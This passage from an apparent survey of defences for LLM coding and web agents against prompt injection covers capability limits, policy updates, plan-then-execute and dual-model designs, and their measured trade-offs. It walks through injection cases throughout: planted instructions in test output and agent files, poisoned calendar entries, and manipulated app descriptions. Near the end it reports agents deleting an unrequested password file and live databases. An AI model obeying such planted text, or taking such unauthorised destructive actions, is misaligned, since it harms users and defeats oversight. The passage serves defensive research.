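Bouras and colleagues built a system called CapScope that applies this idea to coding agents. In their opening example, a programmer asks for a fix to some failing tests in a login module. An orchestrator agent sends a *runner* to run the tests and a *patcher* to edit the code. The test output contains a planted instruction to change a signing key, which would let an attacker forge logins. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a deny-list of sensitive files wouldn't cover it. An allow-list for the whole task has to permit edits to source files so that the patcher can make the repair. But the runner, which reads the planted instruction, doesn't need to edit anything.

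CapScope gives each agent its own set of *capabilities*. A capability, written Cap[e, φ], combines one kind of effect e (reading, writing or executing) with a test φ that returns true or false for a call's arguments. It covers a call if the function has effect e and the arguments pass the test.

For reading and writing, φ resolves any links and shortcuts in the file's path, then checks whether the file is in a given folder. For executing, φ splits a compound command into its parts and checks whether each part begins with permitted words. A capability for `pytest`, a program that runs tests, therefore doesn't cover `pytest` followed by some other command. The harness stores all capabilities outside the conversation so that the model cannot change them.

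Three rules determine how capabilities come into being and what they do:

- **Mint** creates them. Before any agent reads the project, a separate call to a model predicts which permissions the task will need. This model sees only the programmer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
- **Derive** narrows them. When an agent delegates work, it proposes capabilities for the new agent. The harness keeps a proposed capability Cap[e, φ′] only if the ceiling for that delegation contains some Cap[e, φ] such that φ is true whenever φ′ is. It drops the rest.
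- **Invoke** uses them. The harness runs a call only if the agent that made it holds a capability that covers it. Otherwise the harness refuses, and tells the model so.

The harness can apply the second rule reliably because it stores the tests as lists of folders and opening words. It only has to check whether one folder lies inside another, rather than compare two arbitrary programs. Mint is the only rule that adds authority, so every effect traces back to a permission that the harness created before it read any planted text. A user can approve an extra capability later, which counts as a new use of Mint, but the researchers turned this option off in their experiment.

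In the example, the ceiling allows agents to read the project, write source files and run two testing programs. The runner is only permitted to read the test folder and run `pytest`. It may well follow the planted message and try to change the key, but the harness blocks the attempt. The patcher can still make the repair.

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. The researchers hid an instruction in one of five places: the project's introductory file, a file of instructions for agents, a file describing a skill, a comment in the code, or the output of the tests. The instruction asked for something that might be reasonable in other maintenance work but wasn't needed to fix the bug, such as running a utility in the project. The researchers tried every combination of project and hiding place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs.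 The agents were identical and all ran on the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Injected action occurred | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed deny-list for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The deny-list made almost no difference, because the injected actions were ordinary ones that weren't on it. Fitting one policy to the task helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came with CapScope. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness stopped it in all but three of those.

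All three attacks came through the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks to two causes. A capability may be broader than a subtask needs, such as when it covers a folder instead of one file. Planted text may also influence how an agent describes a subtask, so that the new agent gets a permission the attacker wanted. Both can happen only within the ceiling.

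CapScope more than doubled the mean time compared with no restrictions, though this is partly because five runs hit the 15-minute limit. Agents often kept trying after a refusal, and a person watching could have stopped them sooner. Seven repairs failed, two of them because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner found the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time.

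Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 33 and 3. Bouras and colleagues tested only one model and five small repairs, so it is less clear how well CapScope would work on a large project, where a model has to predict the necessary permissions from thousands of file names. They recommend using a sandbox alongside CapScope because a permitted command can run other code. For example, `pytest` loads and runs the project's own files.

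### Who writes the policy and how it may change

CapScope's policy comes from a model's prediction and stays fixed unless a person approves an addition. That suits a task whose needs are clear at the start, but the needs of some tasks become clear only along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can tell which functions the agent needs until it has opened the email.

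Their system, Progent, also has a model write the first policy from the user's request. In the example, this policy permits only a search for Alice's email. The list turns out to contain instructions to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes a new policy that also allows reading emails and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's name on Slack, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

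Any of these proposals might come from planted text, so Progent doesn't rely on the model to assess them. Instead, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new policy would allow. If it does, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If the new policy would allow any additional call, Progent requires approval. Limiting messages to one name passes the check, whereas a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger would need approval because it requires a new permission. An organisation can also write fixed rules by hand that no later policy can override.

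Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, travel, email and chat. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. But the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low figure is therefore mostly evidence that the model wrote sensible policies, and only weak evidence about the solver's check. With the first policy alone and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewing might be manageable.

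*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a function's result could lead to an update that loosens Progent's policy. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version without the solver, but it still applies to anyone who leaves automatic approval on.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and limits, such as payments of at most $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. People write and update these policies by hand, without using a model. Before each call, a program checks that the passport is valid, that it lists the capability, and that the arguments break none of the rules. If the program cannot find the passport or the policy, it refuses the call. The rules can contain only comparisons and lookups in lists, with no loops, so the check always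 finishes, typically in about a twentieth of a second. The passport identifies the agent but, as *aiAuthZ* points out, not the person behind each message. An application that serves several users has to check their rights separately.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the passport, tested it in a public contest where contestants tried to trick a banking agent into making payments. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, but that policy allowed no payments at all, so the result shows little more than that the check ran.

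A later and more informative study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. Three of the contest's levels allowed payments to some recipients but not others. On these levels, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. The check still allowed 25,370 payments, so it did not succeed by blocking every payment.

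A program that checks each recipient against a list should let no forbidden payments through, and the study confirms that this one doesn't. The study doesn't show that the account's owner wanted the permitted payments. The forbidden payments were also rare to begin with, and half of them came from two of the contest's 790 relevant sessions. Uchibeke therefore gives a cautious upper limit of 0.38% for the share of sessions in which an attack might still get through.

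Planted text can't change a fixed policy written by hand, but whoever writes the policy has to foresee every legitimate need. That is manageable for a bank's payment limits, but it would be much harder for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in a user's inbox. Progent's updates are more useful for such an assistant, provided that somebody reads the requests for approval.

All three systems can faithfully enforce a bad policy. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Such mistakes occurred in CapScope's small experiment, where overly narrow permissions stopped two repairs and overly broad ones let attacks through.

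## How much the model may decide: fixed menus, plans and programs

CapScope and Progent limit which calls an agent can make. Within those limits, the model still picks each call after reading the result of the last one, so planted text can steer it towards any call the policy allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose restricting that choice so that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns for building such agents. Five form a rough scale of how much the model may decide, from picking an item off a menu to writing a whole program. The sixth removes text from the model's input and can be combined with the others.

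In one of their examples, a user asks an email and calendar assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The user is honest, but anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text into the calendar.

### From a menu to a program

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model sees only the request. It picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote, may fill in an argument or two, and never sees the result. The assistant could handle this request only if the developer had already written a "send schedule" action that takes a day and a contact as arguments. The developer's code would then read the calendar and send the entries unchanged. Text planted in an entry would reach John as part of that entry, but it could not affect what the assistant does, because no model reads it.

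The *plan-then-execute* pattern lets the model combine actions. It still sees only the request at first, and it writes a list of calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The harness then restricts the agent to this list. A model reads the calendar and fills in the body of the email, so planted text can change the body in any way, but it cannot add a call or change the recipient. Changing the body can still do damage, since John might receive a message from his employee's own address asking him to approve something he shouldn't. The recipient is fixed only because the user named him. If the user asks the assistant to notify "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the agent has to work out who they are from the mailbox, and planted text could influence the answer.

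The harness has to enforce the plan, and some implementations do this loosely. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes systems that hand each step to a second agent, which works in the ordinary loop of calls and results. The paper recommends giving that agent only the functions its current step needs, so that text it reads during the calendar step cannot make it send an email.

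Under a stricter rule, the harness permanently withdraws every function that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that planted text then cannot leak anything that the plan would not have revealed anyway. The computer-checked proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. In the schedule example, the harness would withdraw the email function before the agent could send the email, so John would receive nothing. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call also counts as secure by this definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent can finish its tasks.

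The *map-reduce* pattern suits tasks with many separate pieces of untrusted text. The harness gives each piece to its own model, which has no functions to call and must answer in a restricted form such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. For the schedule, one model per calendar entry could decide whether the entry concerns work, and ordinary code could then email the entries marked yes. Planted text could change whether its own entry is included, but it could not affect the others. The user would lose any output that requires reading the entries together, such as a note that two meetings clash.

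Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, proposed the *dual-model* pattern in 2023. A privileged model reads the request and chooses the calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but cannot call functions. The harness stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name but cannot read. For example, the privileged model fetches the calendar, has the quarantined model format it, and then calls the email function with `$VAR` as the body. Ordinary software replaces `$VAR` with the real text just before the function runs. The privileged model can choose calls step by step instead of fixing the full list at the start.

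Planted text can still make the quarantined model write a false schedule. If the harness has supplied other confidential material, planted text can also make the model include that material in its output. A quarantined model that formats a calendar should therefore receive only the calendar.

In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the model writes a complete program before anything touches the calendar:

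```
entries = calendar.read(today)
schedule = LLM("turn these entries into a readable list", entries)
email.write(schedule, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The second line calls a model that cannot call any functions. Because a program can contain loops and conditions, this pattern can handle tasks that a fixed list cannot, such as writing to every collaborator when their number isn't known in advance. Running such a program safely depends largely on the choice of interpreter.

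Conditions also let an attacker influence which of a program's actions run. Suppose the program sends John the schedule if the day contains meetings, and otherwise tells him that the user is free. Text that makes the quarantined model report no meetings would cause the program to send the second message. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They found that agents operating a computer through its screen need extra protection against it, even when a trusted model has written the full plan in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if every action it takes belongs to the approved plan, and *data-flow integrity* if the outcome also stays within what the user authorised. Fixing a plan or program in advance provides control-flow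 integrity but not data-flow integrity.

The sixth pattern, *context-minimization*, guards against malicious text in the user's own prompt. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's message before the model sees the price and writes its reply. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the six patterns, says he is slightly confused by this one but concludes that it should work if the returned data cannot include any of the original prompt. The pattern would do little for the schedule, where the user is honest and the danger comes from the calendar.

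### Is an action-selector immune to prompt injection?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that the action-selector pattern makes agents "immune to prompt injections". This is true almost by definition if the model reads only a trusted request and picks only from harmless actions, but real systems can violate each of these conditions.

One premise is that no untrusted text reaches the model. An ordinary chat interface can accidentally break this premise. If the user asks a follow-up question and the harness resends the whole conversation, including the last result, any text planted in that result becomes part of the input for the model's second choice.

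Untrusted text can also arrive in the menu. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) demonstrated this on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. IsolateGPT's planner reads the descriptions of the installed apps before choosing among them. The researchers gave it two taxi apps and asked for a fare from each. A sentence planted in one app's description led the planner to leave out the other app, so the user saw only one fare. This happened before either app had run, so hiding the apps' results from the planner would not have helped. An action-selector needs trusted descriptions as well as a one-way flow of results. If either is missing, an attacker can influence the choice of action, though only among the actions on the menu.

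A second premise is that every action on the menu is acceptable whenever the model might choose it. The pattern stops an attacker from adding actions, but it doesn't make the listed ones harmless. Even without an attacker, a chatbot that can cancel orders might cancel one when the customer only wanted to change the delivery date. Xu and colleagues found that models make such needless calls. If the menu includes a function like `run_query`, whose argument is itself a program, the model can take far more actions than the menu lists.

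Finally, the user's request has to be trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count hostile text from the user as prompt injection, so their claim of immunity has to cover it. But they also note that a user may be malicious or may paste in text from an attacker's website. Such text can select any action on the menu and supply its arguments, so an honest customer who pasted in a stranger's text might lose an order. A dishonest customer who can cancel only their own orders gains nothing, since the shop's website already lets them do that.

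For hostile requests, they suggest combining the pattern with context-minimization, so that the harness removes the prompt before the agent replies. This protects the wording of the reply but not the choice of action, because the model has to read the prompt to choose.

### What two agents lose

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for each of ten applications. One application is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer. It answers questions about prices, dimensions and opening hours, and it can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. The company writes its own reference material, so the main danger comes from the customer's message. A customer might paste in text that extracts their personal data, or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

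The mildest restriction is a classifier that refuses messages unrelated to furniture. It reduces usefulness little, apart from some false refusals, but it classifies each message as a whole, so a customer can get a forbidden request through by putting it next to a question about sofas. An action-selector is stricter. The developers list the requests that a genuine customer might make. The harness compares each message with the list using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and carries out a listed request if the message is close enough to it. An attacker may be able to craft a message that matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to execute. However, the chatbot also refuses reasonable requests that are unlike anything on the list.

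The retailer may still want a model to turn the raw result into a friendly reply. With context-minimization, the model receives the cleaned-up request and the result, but not the customer's own words. In a medical chatbot with a similar design, the reply can't reflect anything the patient wrote that was left out of the summary of symptoms. Similarly, a furniture customer who mentioned a narrow staircase would presumably get the sofa's dimensions with no comment on whether it will fit. The harness also has to check who is logged in, because none of these designs stops one customer from returning another's order.

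Another of the ten is a database agent that answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. It writes an SQL query, reads the rows, writes Python to analyse or plot them, and repeats these steps until it judges the answer good enough. Anyone who can write to the database can plant text in those rows.

The main restriction is that no model may read the rows. The model writes the query and the analysis code in advance, and only the code touches the data, so text planted in the data can't influence a model. The agent can still run a single query and chart the result, so it could show the distribution of salaries in a department about as well as before. But it can no longer check a result and try another table if half the year is missing, which may make its answer about the sales outlook misleading. If the developers let a model check whether the answer is sufficient,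 they make it possible to attack the agent through planted text again.

The other measures limit the agent's usefulness less but also protect less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that running the Python in a sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but confidential figures can still leak through the analysis and charts it produces. They consider it impractical to ask the user to approve every data transfer, because the number of requests grows with every question and every attempt.

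A restriction therefore reduces an agent's usefulness more when the agent needs to react to what it reads, as the database agent often does. For the email and calendar assistant, a fixed plan is expected to reduce usefulness only slightly in most cases, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Shi and colleagues' example of the to-do list from Alice is an exception, and a user might well consider it an ordinary request.

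### ACE: planning before looking at the apps

The attack on IsolateGPT shows a problem for any agent that plans first. The planner needs information about which functions exist, but strangers may have written the descriptions of those functions. Li and colleagues built ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), whose planner never receives those descriptions.

1. A model reads only the user's request, along with an optional trusted note about the setting. It invents the apps it would like to have, giving each a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a program that uses them. For John's email, it might invent a `CalendarReader` and an `EmailSender`.
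2. The system matches each invented app to an installed one. It first discards installed apps whose descriptions are too dissimilar. A model then considers each remaining pair separately and decides whether the installed app can do the invented app's job. Because it judges every pair on its own, one app's description cannot talk it out of choosing a rival.
3. The system checks where information would flow. Each installed app has a clearance for certain kinds of data, and the user specifies the rules for where data may flow. If the program would pass bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data, the system rejects that match.
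4. An orchestrator runs the program, with each app in its own container. It checks the type of every result. The program may contain conditions that depend on a result, but no model reads the results to decide what to do next.

In one attack on the taxi example, the malicious app returned instructions instead of a fare. IsolateGPT followed them and reported an inflated price for the rival app. ACE reported the rival's true fare and a type error for the malicious app, because the text that app returned was not a number.

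ACE never ran the attacker's app when tested on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which an app's output contains an injected instruction to use another app. This held whichever model did the planning, but ACE's usefulness depended heavily on the model. It ran the app that the task called for in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. With GPT-4o, nearly all the failures came from the matching step. Once ACE had found a suitable app, the program ran without error 99.1% of the time. The matching failures seem to occur because the model plans without seeing the apps, so it sometimes designs a plan around one that isn't installed.

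In a second set of tests, called Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app in three of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these as security failures, because the injected text played no part and the app's description fitted the user's task. That is fair given what the test measures, but the three trials also show a limit of the design. ACE prevents an app from interfering with the plan or with other apps, but it cannot detect whether an app with a convincing description is malicious. A malicious email app with a plain, accurate description could still receive the user's schedule if its label permits that kind of data.

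Both benchmarks use simulated apps and do not check whether the final answer is right. A third benchmark, from the software company LangChain, does check this. With GPT-4.1, ACE got 95% of the tasks right when it had one tool to call repeatedly, 80% when it had to choose among 26 tools, and 86% when it had to combine facts from a small database. The average request took between 12 and 21 seconds and cost between 1 and 27 cents. The 26-tool tasks were the most expensive, because the system may have to compare every invented app with every installed one. The researchers also could not formally prove that the flow checks catch every leak, because ACE's planning language is a cut-down version of Python, whose behaviour is too complex.

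### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

A planner that never sees untrusted content cannot help when the content determines the task. For example, an agent that fixes bugs needs the contents of the bug report, and in a public project anyone can write one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the dual-model pattern and opens a narrow channel between the two models. The quarantined model may send the privileged one whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, choices from a developer-written list, and combinations of these, but not free text. The paper argues that a number between 0 and 10 cannot contain an instruction. It also limits the length of lists so that an attacker cannot spell out a message in numbers.

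They built three agents this way and compared each with an unprotected version:

- A shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each, along with the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent negotiates a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots. It also stores a description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged model cannot read.
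- A bug-fixing agent receives the kind of bug, the expected difficulty of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. From these, a planning model writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the bug report then returns the number of the best one.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
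|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains for the first two agents amount to three shopping requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100, so they are probably due to chance. Protection did not measurably reduce these agents' performance. A few numbers or time slots capture most of what the privileged model needs from a review or a scheduling email. But much of a bug report's value lies in the explanation, and the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with protection. Designing its restricted message also took considerable trial and error.

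The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the researchers ran the attacks mainly to confirm them. The zeros cover injected instructions but not false information, so a dishonest bug report can still lead the quarantined model to name the wrong file, or the judge to pick the worst of the three plans. The hidden meeting description is also a risk, because it goes into the user's calendar unread, and the next assistant to read that calendar might be the one sending today's schedule to John.

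For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a slightly looser restriction, which passes on descriptions of outside software in a strict format, with function names limited to, say, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive that. Willison doubts it, because an inventive attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the permitted words in advance, but can't choose the names in other people's software.

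*Twin Agent* (2026) takes a looser approach, in which one agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts on them. In its tests, this kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks. Developers can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by changing how long the hints may be. But even a short hint is free text, so the design offers no formal guarantee.

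### Can a general-purpose agent be made safe?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "unlikely" that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees of safety as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language models. Such an agent has powerful functions, takes on arbitrary tasks and reads material from strangers. Better models and better attack detectors might make it safer, but these improvements are heuristic, meaning they often work but come with no guarantee, and an attacker can search for the cases where they fail. The researchers recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

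An agent can handle many kinds of tasks without choosing its actions as it reads. It can write a new program for each request, and each program can be as restricted as one a developer wrote for that task alone. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach for agents that use websites in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. They reviewed the tasks in WebArena, a widely used benchmark set on imitation shops, forums and coding sites, and judged that an agent could write the whole program in advance for every task. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need to call a model while running. For the other 19%, it would need a model to interpret text, such as when summarising reviews, but that model would not need access to any functions.

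That judgement depends on every website offering a complete, documented set of functions, but few do. A planner can't rely on a click having a fixed meaning, because clicking the same spot on the screen may open a product on one page and buy it on another. The forum in WebArena has only 16 ready-made functions, enough for a third of its tasks.

Members of the same group then wrote the missing functions by hand and built the agent, Baya, which they describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Baya writes and tests a Python program without access to the website, and a separate process then runs it. If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, but it receives only error messages from the trusted functions, and these messages must not repeat anything a visitor to the site wrote.

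Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models. An agent that chose its actions one at a time completed 66.7% with the same functions and a browser, and 55.1% with a browser alone. In 84 attack scenarios, planted text never influenced Baya's actions. It influenced the agent with functions and a browser in 16.2% of cases and the agent with only a browser in 25.5%, though attackers almost never achieved their full goal against any of the three. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the agent with the same functions, and cost about twice as much.

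So restricting the agent did not make it less useful overall, which counts against the idea that security always reduces usefulness. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya's lead shrank to 2.4 points, and it did worse than the step-by-step agent on both shopping sites. In the attack tests on the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no attack succeeded against either Baya or the step-by-step agent with the same functions, but Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the step-by-step agent completed 91.7%.

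An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans as lists of calls in JSON, which a fixed program carried out. Switching to Python raised the average success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 66.9% to 82.4%. The rate rose most on the shopping sites, probably because their tasks involve sorting and filtering long lists of results. Python gave the model more freedom in writing the plan, but the model still had to finish writing before it could see any untrusted text.

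This evidence weakens the pessimistic view without refuting it. Baya is general across tasks, but somebody has to prepare each website and update its functions as the site changes. WebArena's tasks also have outcomes that a program can score, and Chow and colleagues left out the vaguely worded ones. Real requests are often vaguer, so an agent can probably plan fewer than 100% of them in advance. Chow and colleagues also explicitly exclude attacks that change the outcome without adding an action, such as a seller's text that persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit.

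No planner can write a program for a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says" without reading the email. Chow and colleagues suggest that when an agent finds that it needs to do something its program does not cover, it should stop, explain the problem and wait for a new request, so that any new instructions come from the user.

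## What a list of permitted functions cannot rule out

Even a strict plan or policy leaves an agent with a set of permitted calls. Restricting the agent to this set guarantees that every effect belongs to E(f, a), the effects of a listed function f on arguments a that the dispatcher accepted. Much harm is still possible. A function may do more than its reviewers foresaw, do damage only in combination with another, do the wrong thing on a particular occasion, or change after the review. The people who write the list may also make it too broad, or stop reading the requests for exceptions.

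### Permitted commands that run other code

Coding agents have the hardest lists to write, because the entries are usually shell commands instead of functions that somebody wrote for the agent. When the model proposes a command, the harness compares its text with a set of rules. Each rule allows the command, refuses it or refers it to the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared how six harnesses do this:

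| Harness | How users' own rules match a command | Built-in rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Wildcards | about 150 |
| Codex | Prefixes | 120 |
| OpenCode | Wildcards | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Regular expressions | 75 |
| Cursor | Wildcards, for allowing only | none |
| Copilot in VS Code | Regular expressions | 122 |

A prefix rule accepts any command that begins with certain words. If a programmer permits the prefix `pytest`, for example, the command `pytest tests/login` runs without a request for approval. A wildcard rule contains a placeholder that stands for any text, and a regular expression describes a pattern more exactly. A well-designed harness, such as CapScope, also checks each part of a compound command separately.

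All three methods check a command's wording, which is a poor guide to its effects. A deny-list can miss commands that have the same effect as a banned one. An allow-list can let through unwanted effects, because what a permitted command does can depend on its arguments and the files around it. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 52 of them a filter that checked only wording was among the causes. Some involved permitted commands that could write files or run arbitrary code when given certain arguments.

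The files matter most for a test runner. `pytest` finds the test files in a project, loads them as Python code and runs them, and the tests load the project's own code. Its effects therefore depend on the state s of the machine as well as the function and its arguments, so E(f, a) should be E(f, a, s). For `top_countries`, s is the sales table, which changes the answer but not the kind of effect. For `pytest`, s includes programs, and in a shared project strangers may have written some of them. A reviewer can't tell from the code of `pytest` alone what a future run will do. An agent that may both edit the project and run its tests can in effect run any Python program.

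The limit applies to CapScope too, as Bouras and colleagues acknowledge. In their login example, the test file that prints the planted instruction is a program that has already run with the user's permissions by the time the instruction appears. An attacker who controls that file could do the damage directly, without using the model. CapScope's read permissions have a similar gap. They govern the function that reads files, but permitted search commands such as `grep` may look in folders that the agent has no permission to read.

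Renaming the command doesn't help, since a vetted function called `run_tests` would load the same files. The better remedy is to control effects where they happen, as a sandbox does. Zhong and colleagues built a complementary tool called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's files. It keeps every change in a separate store and leaves the original files alone. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files were created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Only the user can make the changes permanent.

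YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatter that also deleted documentation. In three, the command was a compiled program with no source code to read. Claude Code on its own failed in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as part of the job, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the originals were still intact and the user could reject the changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. It would be easier to miss among the thousands of files that a large build can touch.

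### Harmless functions in harmful combinations

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, including an assistant that searches and organises the files on a computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDF files and move them into a folder called Taxes. The attacker controls the contents or the name of at least one file, which can easily happen if the user downloads files.

For this request, the assistant could commit in advance to two commands, `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. The task needs both, and neither looks dangerous. But the plan may leave their arguments open, because the assistant has to look at the files before it knows which ones concern tax. Planted text could then lead the model to use only these permitted commands to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

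The sales assistant would have the same problem if somebody added a function for sending email. A developer can test all 350 calls to `top_countries` and confirm that each one only reads figures the manager may see. The email function could be tested just as thoroughly. But a model that can call both functions could email the company's sales figures to a competitor, and testing each function separately would not reveal that risk.

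Checking combinations of functions is much more work than checking each function alone. With nine functions, a reviewer has nine pieces of code to read, but 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs and 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 chains of three different functions to check. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 servers that offer functions through the Model Context Protocol. These servers had 90,200 functions in total, an average of about nine each.

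The program SCAN-MCP has a language model read each function's code and note what it takes in and what it leaves behind, such as a file. The program links two functions of the same server when the second could use something the first produced, and ordinary code discards links that cannot work. Conventional analysis misses these links because neither function calls the other. The model or the user decides to run them in sequence, and that decision does not appear in the source code.

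SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422, or 31%, required several functions. These reports were unconfirmed, so the 31% doesn't measure how common such flaws are. The researchers tested 150 of the reports, from 100 servers, in an isolated sandbox. They confirmed 105 of the 130 that involved a single function and 19 of the 20 that involved a combination. In one confirmed type, a function that checks the wording of commands relied on a file that another function had written, and nothing checked the file.

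The researchers also ran the last function in each of the 19 confirmed combinations without the earlier steps, and the harmful effect never occurred. This is fairly direct evidence that reviewing functions one at a time would have missed these combinations, though the sample is small and SCAN-MCP does not look for combinations across different servers. An agent connected to several servers has more functions to combine and probably more ways to go wrong.

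For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer the map-reduce pattern, which uses a separate isolated model for each file. The worst outcome is then that a malicious file ends up in the Taxes folder. The pattern works well for sorting but less well for another of their examples, in which the assistant renames songs by artist and title, because a title is free text rather than a yes or no.

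A developer can also limit the data instead of the functions. Bouras and colleagues note that under CapScope a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move information to the wrong place. They leave that problem to sandboxes and to information-flow controls, which track where data came from and restrict where it may go. ACE's rule that bank details may not enter an app cleared only for personal data is one such control. Somebody has to label the data first, and a mistake in the labels could still let information move to the wrong place.

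### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

Even a single, well-understood function can be the wrong one to call. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running on the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, though nobody had planted any text to mislead it. An allow-list for this task has to permit deletion, and whoever writes the list in advance cannot know which of these files the user would miss.

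Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location such as a folder of access keys. In two real cases they cite, an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one running in the code editor Cursor erased a company's live database in 2026, along with the backup stored beside it.

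To measure the behaviour, the researchers built 500 scenarios in which the agent could finish the job without overstepping. They ran these on 15 combinations of four coding agents and six models, about 7,500 runs in total, with the harnesses' approval checks off. For each scenario, they wrote rules that flag particular actions, such as deleting the password file, and they recorded both the agent's commands and its internal function calls.

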